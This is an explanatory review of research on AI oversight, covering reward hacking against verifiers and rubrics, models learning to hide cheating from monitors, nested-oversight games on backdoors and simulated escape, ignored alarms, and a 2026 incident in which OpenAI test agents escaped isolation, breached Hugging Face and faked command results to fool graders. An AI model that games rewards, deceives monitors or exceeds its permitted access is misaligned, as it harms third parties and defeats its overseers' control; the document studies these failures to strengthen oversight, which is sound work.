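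gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, more optimisation can improve quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information for any further gain. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling by only about 38%.

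In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and smaller ones learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely and clearly did not follow M or √M. For the smallest reward model, though, log M fits almost as well as √(log M), explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, but a real reward model can generalise to some of them.

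### Verifiers as rewards

Many developers now train models on problems with known answers, using a verifier's verdict as the reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested several verifiers for mathematics. Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right ones on average, often because of an unfamiliar format. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, so a fixed set of rules can become a worse training signal as the supervised system improves.

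To recover the wrongly rejected answers, the researchers passed every rejection to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared the original model with a version fine-tuned as a verifier. On a fixed set of these rejections, the fine-tuned version recovered 62% of the correct answers, compared with 49% for the original. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, compared with 68% for the original.

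The result reversed when each version was used to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The best average score on mathematics tests was 57.3 with the original verifier, 55.6 with the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0 with the rules alone. After about 450 rounds of training, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards rose sharply above those from GPT-4o, which served as an independent check, and true performance then collapsed.

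Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Another specialised verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives irrelevant text more chance to influence the verdict, but the two specialised verifiers also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model wasn't safe either, since it accepted many artificial wrong answers in a separate test. The researchers suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to discover those errors in training.

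Verifiers can also reward answers to open-ended questions using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals they identified the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, and a panel of three leading models judged whether it deserved that credit. The table shows the share of new credits that all three rejected.

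| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the two verifiers agreed with the panel on 83% and 92% of medical criteria. Despite this modest difference, training with the weak verifier produced about seven times as many wrong credits across the two subjects as training with the stronger one. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept improving. Repeating the medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models produced much the same rise in wrong credits, which is consistent with the weak effect of model size found in 2022.

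The stronger verifier didn't guarantee better answers either. Judges who worked from the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, possibly because the rubrics, which even a perfect verifier would have enforced, mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe how reward can rise while correctness falls. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then:

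share of answers that are correct = p(1 − q)

Training raises p, the share of answers the overseer accepts, but the reward does not limit q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 48%. An increase in q can also reinforce itself, because wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of accepted answers.

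Researchers disagree about how often this happens. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some think that reinforcement learning works well despite verifier errors and that any cheating comes from the original model, while others think that training amplifies small traces of cheating. The paper's experiments suggest that much depends on how widely an error applies. Cheating increased when the same error earned rewards on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which prevented learning on one prompt from carrying over to another. This is a problem for specialised overseers with a general weakness, such as a preference for long answers, because exploiting that weakness earns rewards on almost every prompt.

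An overseer's errors can be large even before training begins. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task with an exact verifier and deliberately degraded copies of it. A copy that checked only the outcome did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one (50.4% error). A copy missing one rule got 10.1% of 124,416 cases wrong. Developers seldom have an exact verifier for comparison, so they would usually have to estimate such errors from a sample.

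### Train against the overseer, or keep it for audits

A developer can avoid these problems by using an overseer only to audit finished models, but its findings then do less to improve them. A reader of Steinhardt's argument for oversight assistants raised this dilemma with him. As a supervised system becomes more capable, it could learn to deceive even an overseer that is superhuman at grading. The system would learn less about the overseer from audits than from training.

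Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, and an overseer can detect 90 of them. Training against the overseer might remove 70 of those and teach the model to hide the other 20. The model would then have only 30 bad habits, but the overseer would detect none of them. If the developer had used the overseer only for an audit, they would know about 90 habits but would still need a way to remove them. The better choice depends on how serious the hidden habits are and whether another remedy exists.

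A supervised system learning to hide its cheating from the overseer is a realistic concern. Research on models' written reasoning indicates that penalising a model for writing down its intention to cheat can teach it to cheat without mentioning that intention.

The reader thought the risk might depend on the kind of overseer. Training a model directly against a tool that detects unwanted concepts in its activations seemed to them a bad idea, but training against an investigator's findings might be acceptable. One plausible reason is that a model can avoid detection by representing the same concept differently, without behaving any better. An investigator's findings are about behaviour, although the judge that confirms them can still be wrong.

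Steinhardt agreed with most of this. He also doubted that rewarding and penalising a model's outputs is the right way to align future systems, and thought that studying how training data lead to behaviour was more promising. Developers could then use an audit to find the faulty data or training task, and the overseer's score would never become a reward. But as the reader pointed out, developers won't always be able to trace a behaviour to its source.

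Audits also put some optimisation pressure on an overseer. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit, this is best-of-n selection among models, and the formula above gives a KL divergence of about 1.4, well below the peak of 4 in the earlier example. The analogy is rough, but it suggests that occasional selection applies much less pressure than thousands of training steps. A developer who adjusts the training after every audit, for years, would apply considerably more.

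Monitoring training more closely cannot replace independent evidence. Moya and colleagues compare two situations in which a verifier accepts the same answers, but all of those answers are correct in one situation and some are wrong in the other. The rewards are identical, and so are the training records, so no monitor can distinguish the situations using the records alone. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on those records can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing correct ones.

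In one proposed remedy, the verifier supplies most of the rewards, while an independent source checks whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. The developer uses these checks to correct the direction of training. In simple simulations and in an experiment with a language model, the correction reduced wrong answers and increased correct ones. The theory assumes that the audit labels are true. A systematic mistake by the auditor would also enter the training signal, so a developer using this method still needs separate evidence to judge the final model.

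The proof by Moya and colleagues concerns guarantees, but a warning sign can be useful without a guarantee. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely a model is to give certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four main training runs, this comparison closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The comparison used no outside judge, but it works only if the model's reading of the rubric is a good guide to quality.

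### A supervised system that keeps improving

Keeping an overseer out of training doesn't stop the supervised system from becoming more capable in general. The judges tested on stronger models' answers lost only about 4 points of accuracy, but that test covered a single step up in capability. Engels and colleagues' Elo model allows rough estimates for larger gaps.

In that model, skill at overseeing, or at defeating oversight, rises with general capability between a lower and an upper plateau. The researchers first checked this pattern in a simple game in which players take turns counting and whoever reaches 21 wins. Weak models all played badly, while models above a certain level found the best strategy and could not improve further.

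An opponent that has reached the upper plateau gains nothing from becoming more capable, so a fixed overseer could keep up with it indefinitely. But if the overseer has reached the plateau, a more capable replacement won't do any better.

Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. The process works only if every check succeeds. The table gives the estimated chance of this when the final opponent's general capability is 400 points above the first overseer's, using the best number of steps for each game.

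| Game | Overseers, as general capability rises | Opponents, as general capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden mafia member | improve faster than opponents | improve | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | improve | stay about level | 51.7% |
| Finding a backdoor | improve slightly | improve steeply | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape | improve | stay about level | 9.4% |

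A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. More capable opponents wrote more backdoors that worked, but each working backdoor was no harder to detect, which makes the backdoor result slightly less alarming. All four figures are extrapolations, since the models tested spanned only 274 points of general capability.

Specialised training adds an advantage of δ points to an overseer's rating. Suppose the overseer then stays fixed while the supervised system gains m points in the game for each point of general progress. If the overseer starts with a lead of L points, its chance of success after x points of progress is:

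P(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^((mx − L)/400))

The chance falls to 50% when x = L/m. Adding δ to the lead delays the fall to 50%, or to any other level, by δ/m points of progress. The table, which uses m = 1, compares an overseer that starts level with the supervised system and one that starts 200 points ahead because of specialised training.

| General progress of the supervised system | No specialised training | 200-point advantage |
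|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% |
| 200 | 24% | 50% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% |
| 600 | 3% | 9% |

The specialist's decline always lags by 200 points of progress. If m were 0.25, the same training would delay it by 800 points, and if the supervised system had reached its plateau, the advantage would not run out at all. The point at which the advantage runs out is different from the point at which general-purpose overseers catch up with the specialist, so a specialist could still be the best overseer available long after the supervised system had overtaken it.

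A developer can also rebuild the specialist on each new general model. If the specialised training adds the same δ points every time, and each point of general progress raises the specialist's rating by m_G points and the supervised system's by m, the specialist's lead shrinks only when m is greater than m_G. In that case, the added δ offsets δ/(m − m_G) points of general progress. Finding backdoors is the worst of the four games by this measure, because opponents improved much faster than overseers.

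Even a large advantage for the overseer may not be enough when the supervised system is dangerous. The overseer needs a lead of about 798 Elo points for a 99% chance of success in a single check, and the chance of at least one failure grows with every further check.

An advantage in oversight is more useful in a chain of overseers than in a single check. Suppose both sides gain one game point for each point of general capability, and the final opponent is 400 points ahead. If overseers have no advantage over equally capable opponents, a single check succeeds 9% of the time, and splitting it into two reduces the chance to 6%. If specialised training gives each overseer a 400-point advantage, a single check succeeds 50% of the time, and splitting it into two raises the chance to 58%. Nested oversight therefore depends on having good specialists at every step.

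These calculations assume that a single rating describes how well an overseer does against any opponent. The Go experiments show that this assumption can fail badly when an opponent trains against one particular system. A program trained this way beat KataGo in 97% of games, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 604 points, yet it lost to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. No set of ratings can fit all three results. Similarly, a supervised system trained on an overseer's verdicts could defeat that overseer without becoming more capable in general.

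## Unassigned hazards, ignored alarms and misplaced trust

Oversight can fail even when every overseer is as accurate as its tests predicted. Suppose a company uses one classifier to screen requests for help with weapons and another to block dangerous actions by its AI agents. If the company's assistant tells one customer another customer's address, both classifiers may correctly flag nothing, because neither is designed to detect leaks. When an overseer detects a problem, its alarm has no effect unless a program or a person acts on it.

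### Hazards that no overseer checks for

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested how well language models detect leaks of this kind. In each of 40 invented settings, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail and the assistant states a value. A monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the value belongs to someone else. The monitors were nine prompted general-purpose models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

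Some leaks are impossible to detect from a single exchange, because a plausible address gives no sign of whose it is. Xu's measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of clean exchanges a monitor approves and the share of leaks it blocks. For any monitor that reads one exchange:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of clean exchanges and leaks. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of exchanges. If A is the set of exchanges a monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], which can't exceed ½ + ½TV. A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly the exchanges that are more likely under P₀ than under P₁.

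Xu built the test so that TV had a known value. In some leaks, the assistant stated a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of an address. In the rest, the leaked value and the user's own came from the same pool, and a coin toss decided which one was the user's. TV therefore equals the share of leaks with a value of the wrong type.

When no leak had a value of the wrong type, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible result. When every leak had one, a 20-line program that looked up the valid values for each field scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

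More capable models did not clearly do better. The rank correlation between capability and the shortfall was 0.15 (p = 0.71), but a comparison of nine models can detect only a large effect, and this one included none of today's leading models.

A missing instruction explained most of the shortfall. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the stated value was the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. They stayed at chance on the undetectable leaks, as the theory requires. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16.2 points, so limited capability could still account for some of them.

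A monitor needs more evidence to detect the other leaks. Xu ran the same request again after changing the other customers' data, and gave the monitor both replies. If the stated value changes, other customers' data must be affecting it. The models averaged 65.8% with the two replies alone and 90.0% when Xu also told them to compare the values. When asked to imagine the second reply instead, they scored 50.4%, and the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time.

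This remedy was less reliable when Xu applied it to sycophancy, by reversing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the verdict also changed. The average was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the comparison rule (89%) than without it (99%).

A monitor that compares only one specified item may also miss leaks elsewhere. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. When they looked for any difference between replies, they caught 90.4% of the incidental leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges, because an assistant rarely words two replies identically.

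Xu's model of this trade-off supposes that a reply contains m details, that a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and that each detail varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. For a monitor that checks s details:

- share of leaks caught = 1 − (1 − s/m)(1 − q)ˢ
- share of clean replies flagged = 1 − (1 − q)ˢ

If there are ten details and each has a 10% chance of varying harmlessly, a monitor that checks one detail catches 19% of leaks and flags 10% of clean replies. Checking all ten catches every leak but flags 65% of clean replies. If comparing meaning instead of wording lowers the chance of harmless variation to 1%, checking all ten flags under 10% of clean replies. To have an overseer check more without raising too many false alarms, a developer therefore also has to make it less sensitive to harmless differences.

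Two leading language models, acting as judges, approved all 40 settings in an earlier version of Xu's test and missed a flaw. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by guessing from size alone. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

### Dangers left out of a report

A narrow instruction can also make a model leave out a danger it is able to describe. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest. Four general models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time when Shin asked for all significant findings. When Shin asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule,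 GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

In 69–75% of cases, the two OpenAI models completed their task, the nodule work-up, but left out the life-threatening finding. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

Newer and larger models varied widely. In 24 of the radiology scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when given a narrow instruction, although for the ordinary work-up request this result rests on only nine usable pairs of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96% of cases, and in 96% when the instruction explicitly forbade mentioning anything else. Shin suggests that developers may differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers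 when they train their models.

Some omissions may not be faults, since a model told to report only the nodule is doing what the user asked. Shin replies that instructions cause the same kind of omission in people. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. The omissions after the work-up request are also more worrying than those after the explicit ban, because the request didn't forbid the models to mention anything.

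Shin generated the scenarios from templates and used language models to judge the replies, so the rates may not hold for real medical reports. In a small further test, a second model with an open-ended instruction reviewed 24 reports from GPT-4o-mini and caught every omission, but it also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 cases with no hidden danger. That rate would overwhelm reviewers with false alerts wherever real dangers are rare.

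Both studies used general models with narrow instructions, so their results apply only partly to trained specialists. Xu's limit holds for any overseer that reads a single exchange, regardless of its training. A specialist might come closer to that limit, because training on examples of leaks could teach it to make the comparison without being told to.

Omissions could be worse in a specialist. GPT-4o could describe the collapsed lung when asked an open question, but a safety classifier with a fixed list of hazards can't report a hazard that isn't on the list, and may never have learned to recognise it. Changing the instructions may not help, since doing so had little effect on some of the fine-tuned judges that Huang and colleagues examined in 2024. Neither Xu nor Shin tested a trained specialist, so these are inferences from how such systems work.

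### Alarms without consequences

A flag from an overseer prevents harm only if something stops the supervised system. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, separates p_d, the probability that an audit flags a harmful plan, from p_e, the probability that the controlling program halts once it receives the flag. The chance that the audit stops a harmful plan is then:

p_d × p_e

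If an auditor flags 90% of harmful plans and the program halts on 5% of the flags, the audit stops 4.5% of harmful plans. Improving the auditor so that it flags 99% of them raises this only to 4.95%. Keeping the original auditor but making the program halt on every flag would raise it to 90%.

Wang inspected five frameworks for building AI agents, including LangChain and AutoGen, and found that all of them treat audit results as advisory. The program records the warning and continues. According to Wang, the developers of these frameworks introduced self-criticism to improve the quality of an agent's work, so they had no reason to make it stop the program.

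To measure the effect, Wang inserted a harmful step into an agent's plan and had the same model review the plan. In one condition, the program only logged any warning. In the other, which used an identical auditor, a warning stopped the task.

With five closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful outcomes occurred in 26–58% of runs when warnings were advisory and in 0–2% when they were binding. Binding warnings stopped at most one of 50 harmless tasks for any model. In a separate pool of runs that also included open models, harmful outcomes fell from 48.3% to 10.8%.

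Making warnings binding helped much less on a larger set of tasks, because many of Grok-4.3's warnings were not in a form the program could read. Its harmful outcomes fell only from 62.2% to 31.7%. A specialised classifier that outputs a label or score should usually avoid this problem, though some of the classifiers Young tested also gave unreadable answers.

Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether an unclear warning should stop a task. The rate of harmful outcomes after such warnings was 0.71%, compared with 15.0% under fixed rules and 2.63% with a prompt alone. But for one type of unclear warning, the trained model also halted every harmless task.

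Wang's stronger claim, that better detection has almost no value in these frameworks because p_e is close to zero, fits the results poorly. Wang's auditor flagged about 71% of harmful plans, so the theory predicts harmful outcome rates of nearly 100% with advisory warnings and at least 29% with binding ones. The pooled rates were far lower, at 48.3% and 10.8%. Wang attributes the difference under advisory warnings to models that stopped or abandoned the task by themselves. More generally, the theory assumes that every plan the program doesn't halt will cause harm, but many of the inserted steps evidently failed for other reasons.

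The comparison between advisory and binding warnings doesn't depend on that theory, but it has limits too. Wang inserted the harmful steps, and general models reviewed their own plans, so the experiment doesn't show how often real agents continue after a specialist's warning. Two language models judged the outcomes and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

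Operators also have good reason not to halt on every alarm, because most alarms are false when harm is rare. Many therefore let a person decide whether to halt.

### Reading silence as safety

The person who makes that decision may gradually stop checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, and so is least prepared to intervene when the machine fails.

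People who supervise AI agents and have to approve one action after another report that they stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. In one study that the paper reviews, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paid testers who let most of the planted dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment may have had the same problem.

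Expertise doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians examined chest X-rays with either accurate or inaccurate advice. Those who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. This suggests that the problem is partly that people defer to any confident adviser, so warning them that a verdict came from an AI system may not be enough.

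Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own in their position paper. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation, users' own accounts or tasks other than oversight. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is weak evidence of whether an engineer will notice a dangerous command.

They also discuss the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences are a good reason to doubt the comparison, but they don't establish how large the loss of oversight will be.

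A missing alarm gives a reviewer even less to examine than a wrong one. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks contain a particular hazard, and the overseer catches 90% of those cases with very few false alarms. The risk in a task without an alarm is then about 0.1%. If the hazard is outside the overseer's domain and the overseer catches none of the cases, the risk is still 1%. The reviewer sees no alarm in either situation, and needs to know what the overseer can detect to tell them apart.

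An overseer could help by reporting that it can't judge a case, but general models seldom do. When Xu added a "cannot verify" option for undetectable leaks, the models chose it 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of those leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean exchanges. An operator relying on Llama would have seen almost no alarms and might have concluded that there were no leaks.

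Over-reliance could also affect training. If developers treat a tired reviewer's approvals as evidence of good work, the supervised system may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny. This would be overoptimisation of a human overseer's approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential feedback loop but don't claim to have observed it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

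Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

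Few of OpenAI's AI overseers were running during the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it ran the tests without its production safety classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of some models, but mainly those its staff used for coding. Conventional security tools still monitored the research network and raised several alerts.

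| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had disallowed | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop |
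| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a software server that the agents had been using | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and, on 20 July, found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

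The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

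The alert on 27 June most resembles the failure that Wang describes, with people in place of the controlling program. The security tool detected real misconduct and staff found its source, but the test continued. Staff may have decided this partly because they relied too much on the isolated environment. The decision may also have been reasonable given what they knew, since the agents did not break into Hugging Face until two weeks later.

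The incident is better evidence of gaps in coverage and response than of faults in specialised overseers, and neither report shows any such fault. The classifiers and auto-review were not running, and the security tools repeatedly raised alarms. METR did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned changes, so the account of who received each alert and what they did comes from OpenAI alone.

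METR's findings raise doubts about the records that an overseer would have read. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, about 7%, contained command results that agents had faked. All the examples METR found were small tests. Its search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and missed several known cases. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two statements concern different logs or periods.

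The agents' reasoning shows that they expected a model to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and much of their tampering was an attempt to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its leading models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It is also specifying who can decide to pause, and building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. These changes make pausing the default when staff are uncertain, which will interrupt some harmless work.

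OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have detected the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI made both claims after studying what the agents did, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. An earlier page would have prevented the breach only if staff had responded by stopping the test, and they did not stop it after the alert on 27 June.

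## Ways to limit the loss

Developers can respond to a specialised overseer's narrow domain in four main ways. They can send doubtful cases to a stronger overseer, divide the work among several specialists, retrain the overseer as the systems it supervises change, or train it on a much broader range of tasks. Each remedy helps with some kinds of distribution shift but does little about others.

### Escalating doubtful cases

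The simplest remedy is to let a specialist decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to another model. Huang and colleagues tested such a cascade in their 2024 study of fine-tuned judges. The specialist judged every case, and GPT-4 then took over the half where the specialist's confidence was lowest.

The researchers measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a judge puts nearly all its probability on one word and high when it spreads the probability over many. For a verdict of T tokens:

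H = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the probability the judge gives to token v at position t. Some verdicts are easy for any language model to predict, so the researchers subtracted the entropy of the judge's base model, hoping to isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the reference verdicts.

| Test | JudgeLM alone | JudgeLM cascade | Auto-J alone | Auto-J cascade | GPT-4 alone |
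|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 82.8% | 96.4% | 72.8% | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM's own test set | 82.4% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's own test set | 68.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's own test set | 45.3% | 54.1% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 77.5% | 69.1% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

The cascades came within 1.4 and 1.7 points of GPT-4's average while using it for half the cases. This halves the bill for GPT-4, but the operator still has to run the specialist on everything. If the specialist costs c_s per case, the larger model costs c_L, and the specialist escalates a share e of cases, then:

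cost per case = c_s + e × c_L

If a specialist costs a twentieth as much as the larger model and escalates half the cases to it, using both costs 55% as much as using the larger model for every case.

A cascade fails when the specialist is confidently wrong, because those cases never reach the larger model. If the specialist is right in a share A of the cases it keeps, its uncorrected errors make up this share of all cases:

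(1 − e) × (1 − A)

Auto-J was right in 82.1% of the half of the safety test where it was more confident. Its errors there would go uncorrected and make up about 9% of all cases, whereas GPT-4 alone was wrong in only 1.3%. Even if GPT-4 made no mistakes on the other half, the cascade would reach only 91.0% accuracy, so the published 93.9% can't come from the same division of the cases.

The comparison also leaves out the adversarial answer pairs on which fine-tuned judges did worst. JudgeLM scored 23.1% on one such set, and GPT-4 scored 64.2%. If JudgeLM's confidence on that set were unrelated to whether it was right, a cascade would score about 44%, worse than a coin toss. The cascade would score even lower if polished wrong answers made JudgeLM more confident.

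Escalating a fixed half of cases also leaves the specialist to judge the other half, even if all the cases are unfamiliar. A fixed confidence threshold would escalate more of them, but only if the specialist's confidence falls. The experiments with altered words showed that a reward model's accuracy can fall faster than its confidence when answers are slightly unusual.

Subtracting the base model's entropy didn't clearly solve this. On the safety test, which was outside JudgeLM's training domain, JudgeLM was right in 91.6% of the cases the corrected measure ranked most confident, compared with 95.1% for plain entropy. The two measures did about equally well on average.

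A developer could instead train a separate classifier to distinguish the specialist's training inputs from those it now receives. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has found no shift. But unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult, as when the reward model trained on Python judged answers about US history. The classifier would probably have escalated every history question, which would have meant much more review with little benefit on most of them. It would also miss a change of policy that reversed the correct verdict on familiar requests.

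### Escalating suspicious answers

A specialist can also select cases for expensive review without giving the final verdict itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the labelling of training data. A linear probe read the supervised system's activations and scored each answer for signs of deception. Suspicious answers went to a trusted, expensive labeller, and the rest went to a cheap one that a plausible lie could fool. The labelled answers trained a reward model, which then trained the supervised system.

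Undetected deception was less common in larger supervised systems. When the probe caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The researchers kept the probe out of the reward, which reduced the pressure on the supervised system to evade the probe.

The savings depended heavily on the probe's training data, because the expensive labeller would receive every answer the probe flagged. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on data from the same task flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.9% with the same-task probe to between 43% and 67% with the others.

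These probes let through no more deception than the one trained on the same task, so the shift raised costs without weakening oversight. But Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the 90% catch rate on the new data, which requires labelled examples of lies from the new task. A developer without such examples might keep the old threshold, and the shift could then make the probe miss lies without anyone noticing.

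Another version rejects every suspicious answer and uses no expensive labeller during training. It worked almost as well when false alarms were rare, but at a false-alarm rate of 67% it would penalise two-thirds of honest answers. The researchers note that their test was somewhat artificial, because the conversation always contained enough information to expose the lie, and an overseer that read the text would have done better than the probe.

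Probes also raised more false alarms when they were trained on text from other models. One such probe, set to catch a high share of untruthful answers, also flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers. Training the probe on the supervised system's own answers reduced the problem, so escalation depends partly on retraining the probe.

### Dividing the work among specialists

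If one specialist covers too little, a developer can train several and use a router, a program that decides which of them receives each case. This helps with new subjects and new formats, provided that some specialist covers them. If the router chooses the right specialist in a share r of cases, and specialists have accuracy a inside their domains and b outside them:

overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

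A general-purpose overseer with accuracy g is the obvious alternative. The specialists do better on average only if:

r > (g − b) / (a − b)

If specialists are 90% accurate inside their domains and 60% outside them, while a general overseer is 80% accurate, the router has to send more than two-thirds of cases to the right specialist to outperform the general overseer.

The router also has to recognise the domain, which is much easier for some boundaries than others. A program can easily tell whether a case calls for a score or a choice between two answers, but hazards are harder to recognise. A question about a shipping contract looks like a legal matter, but the danger may lie in the chemical being shipped. If the router sends the question to a legal specialist, the chemical specialist never receives it. The router therefore needs much of the knowledge that the developer hoped to divide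 among the specialists. It also needs a default for cases that belong to none of them.

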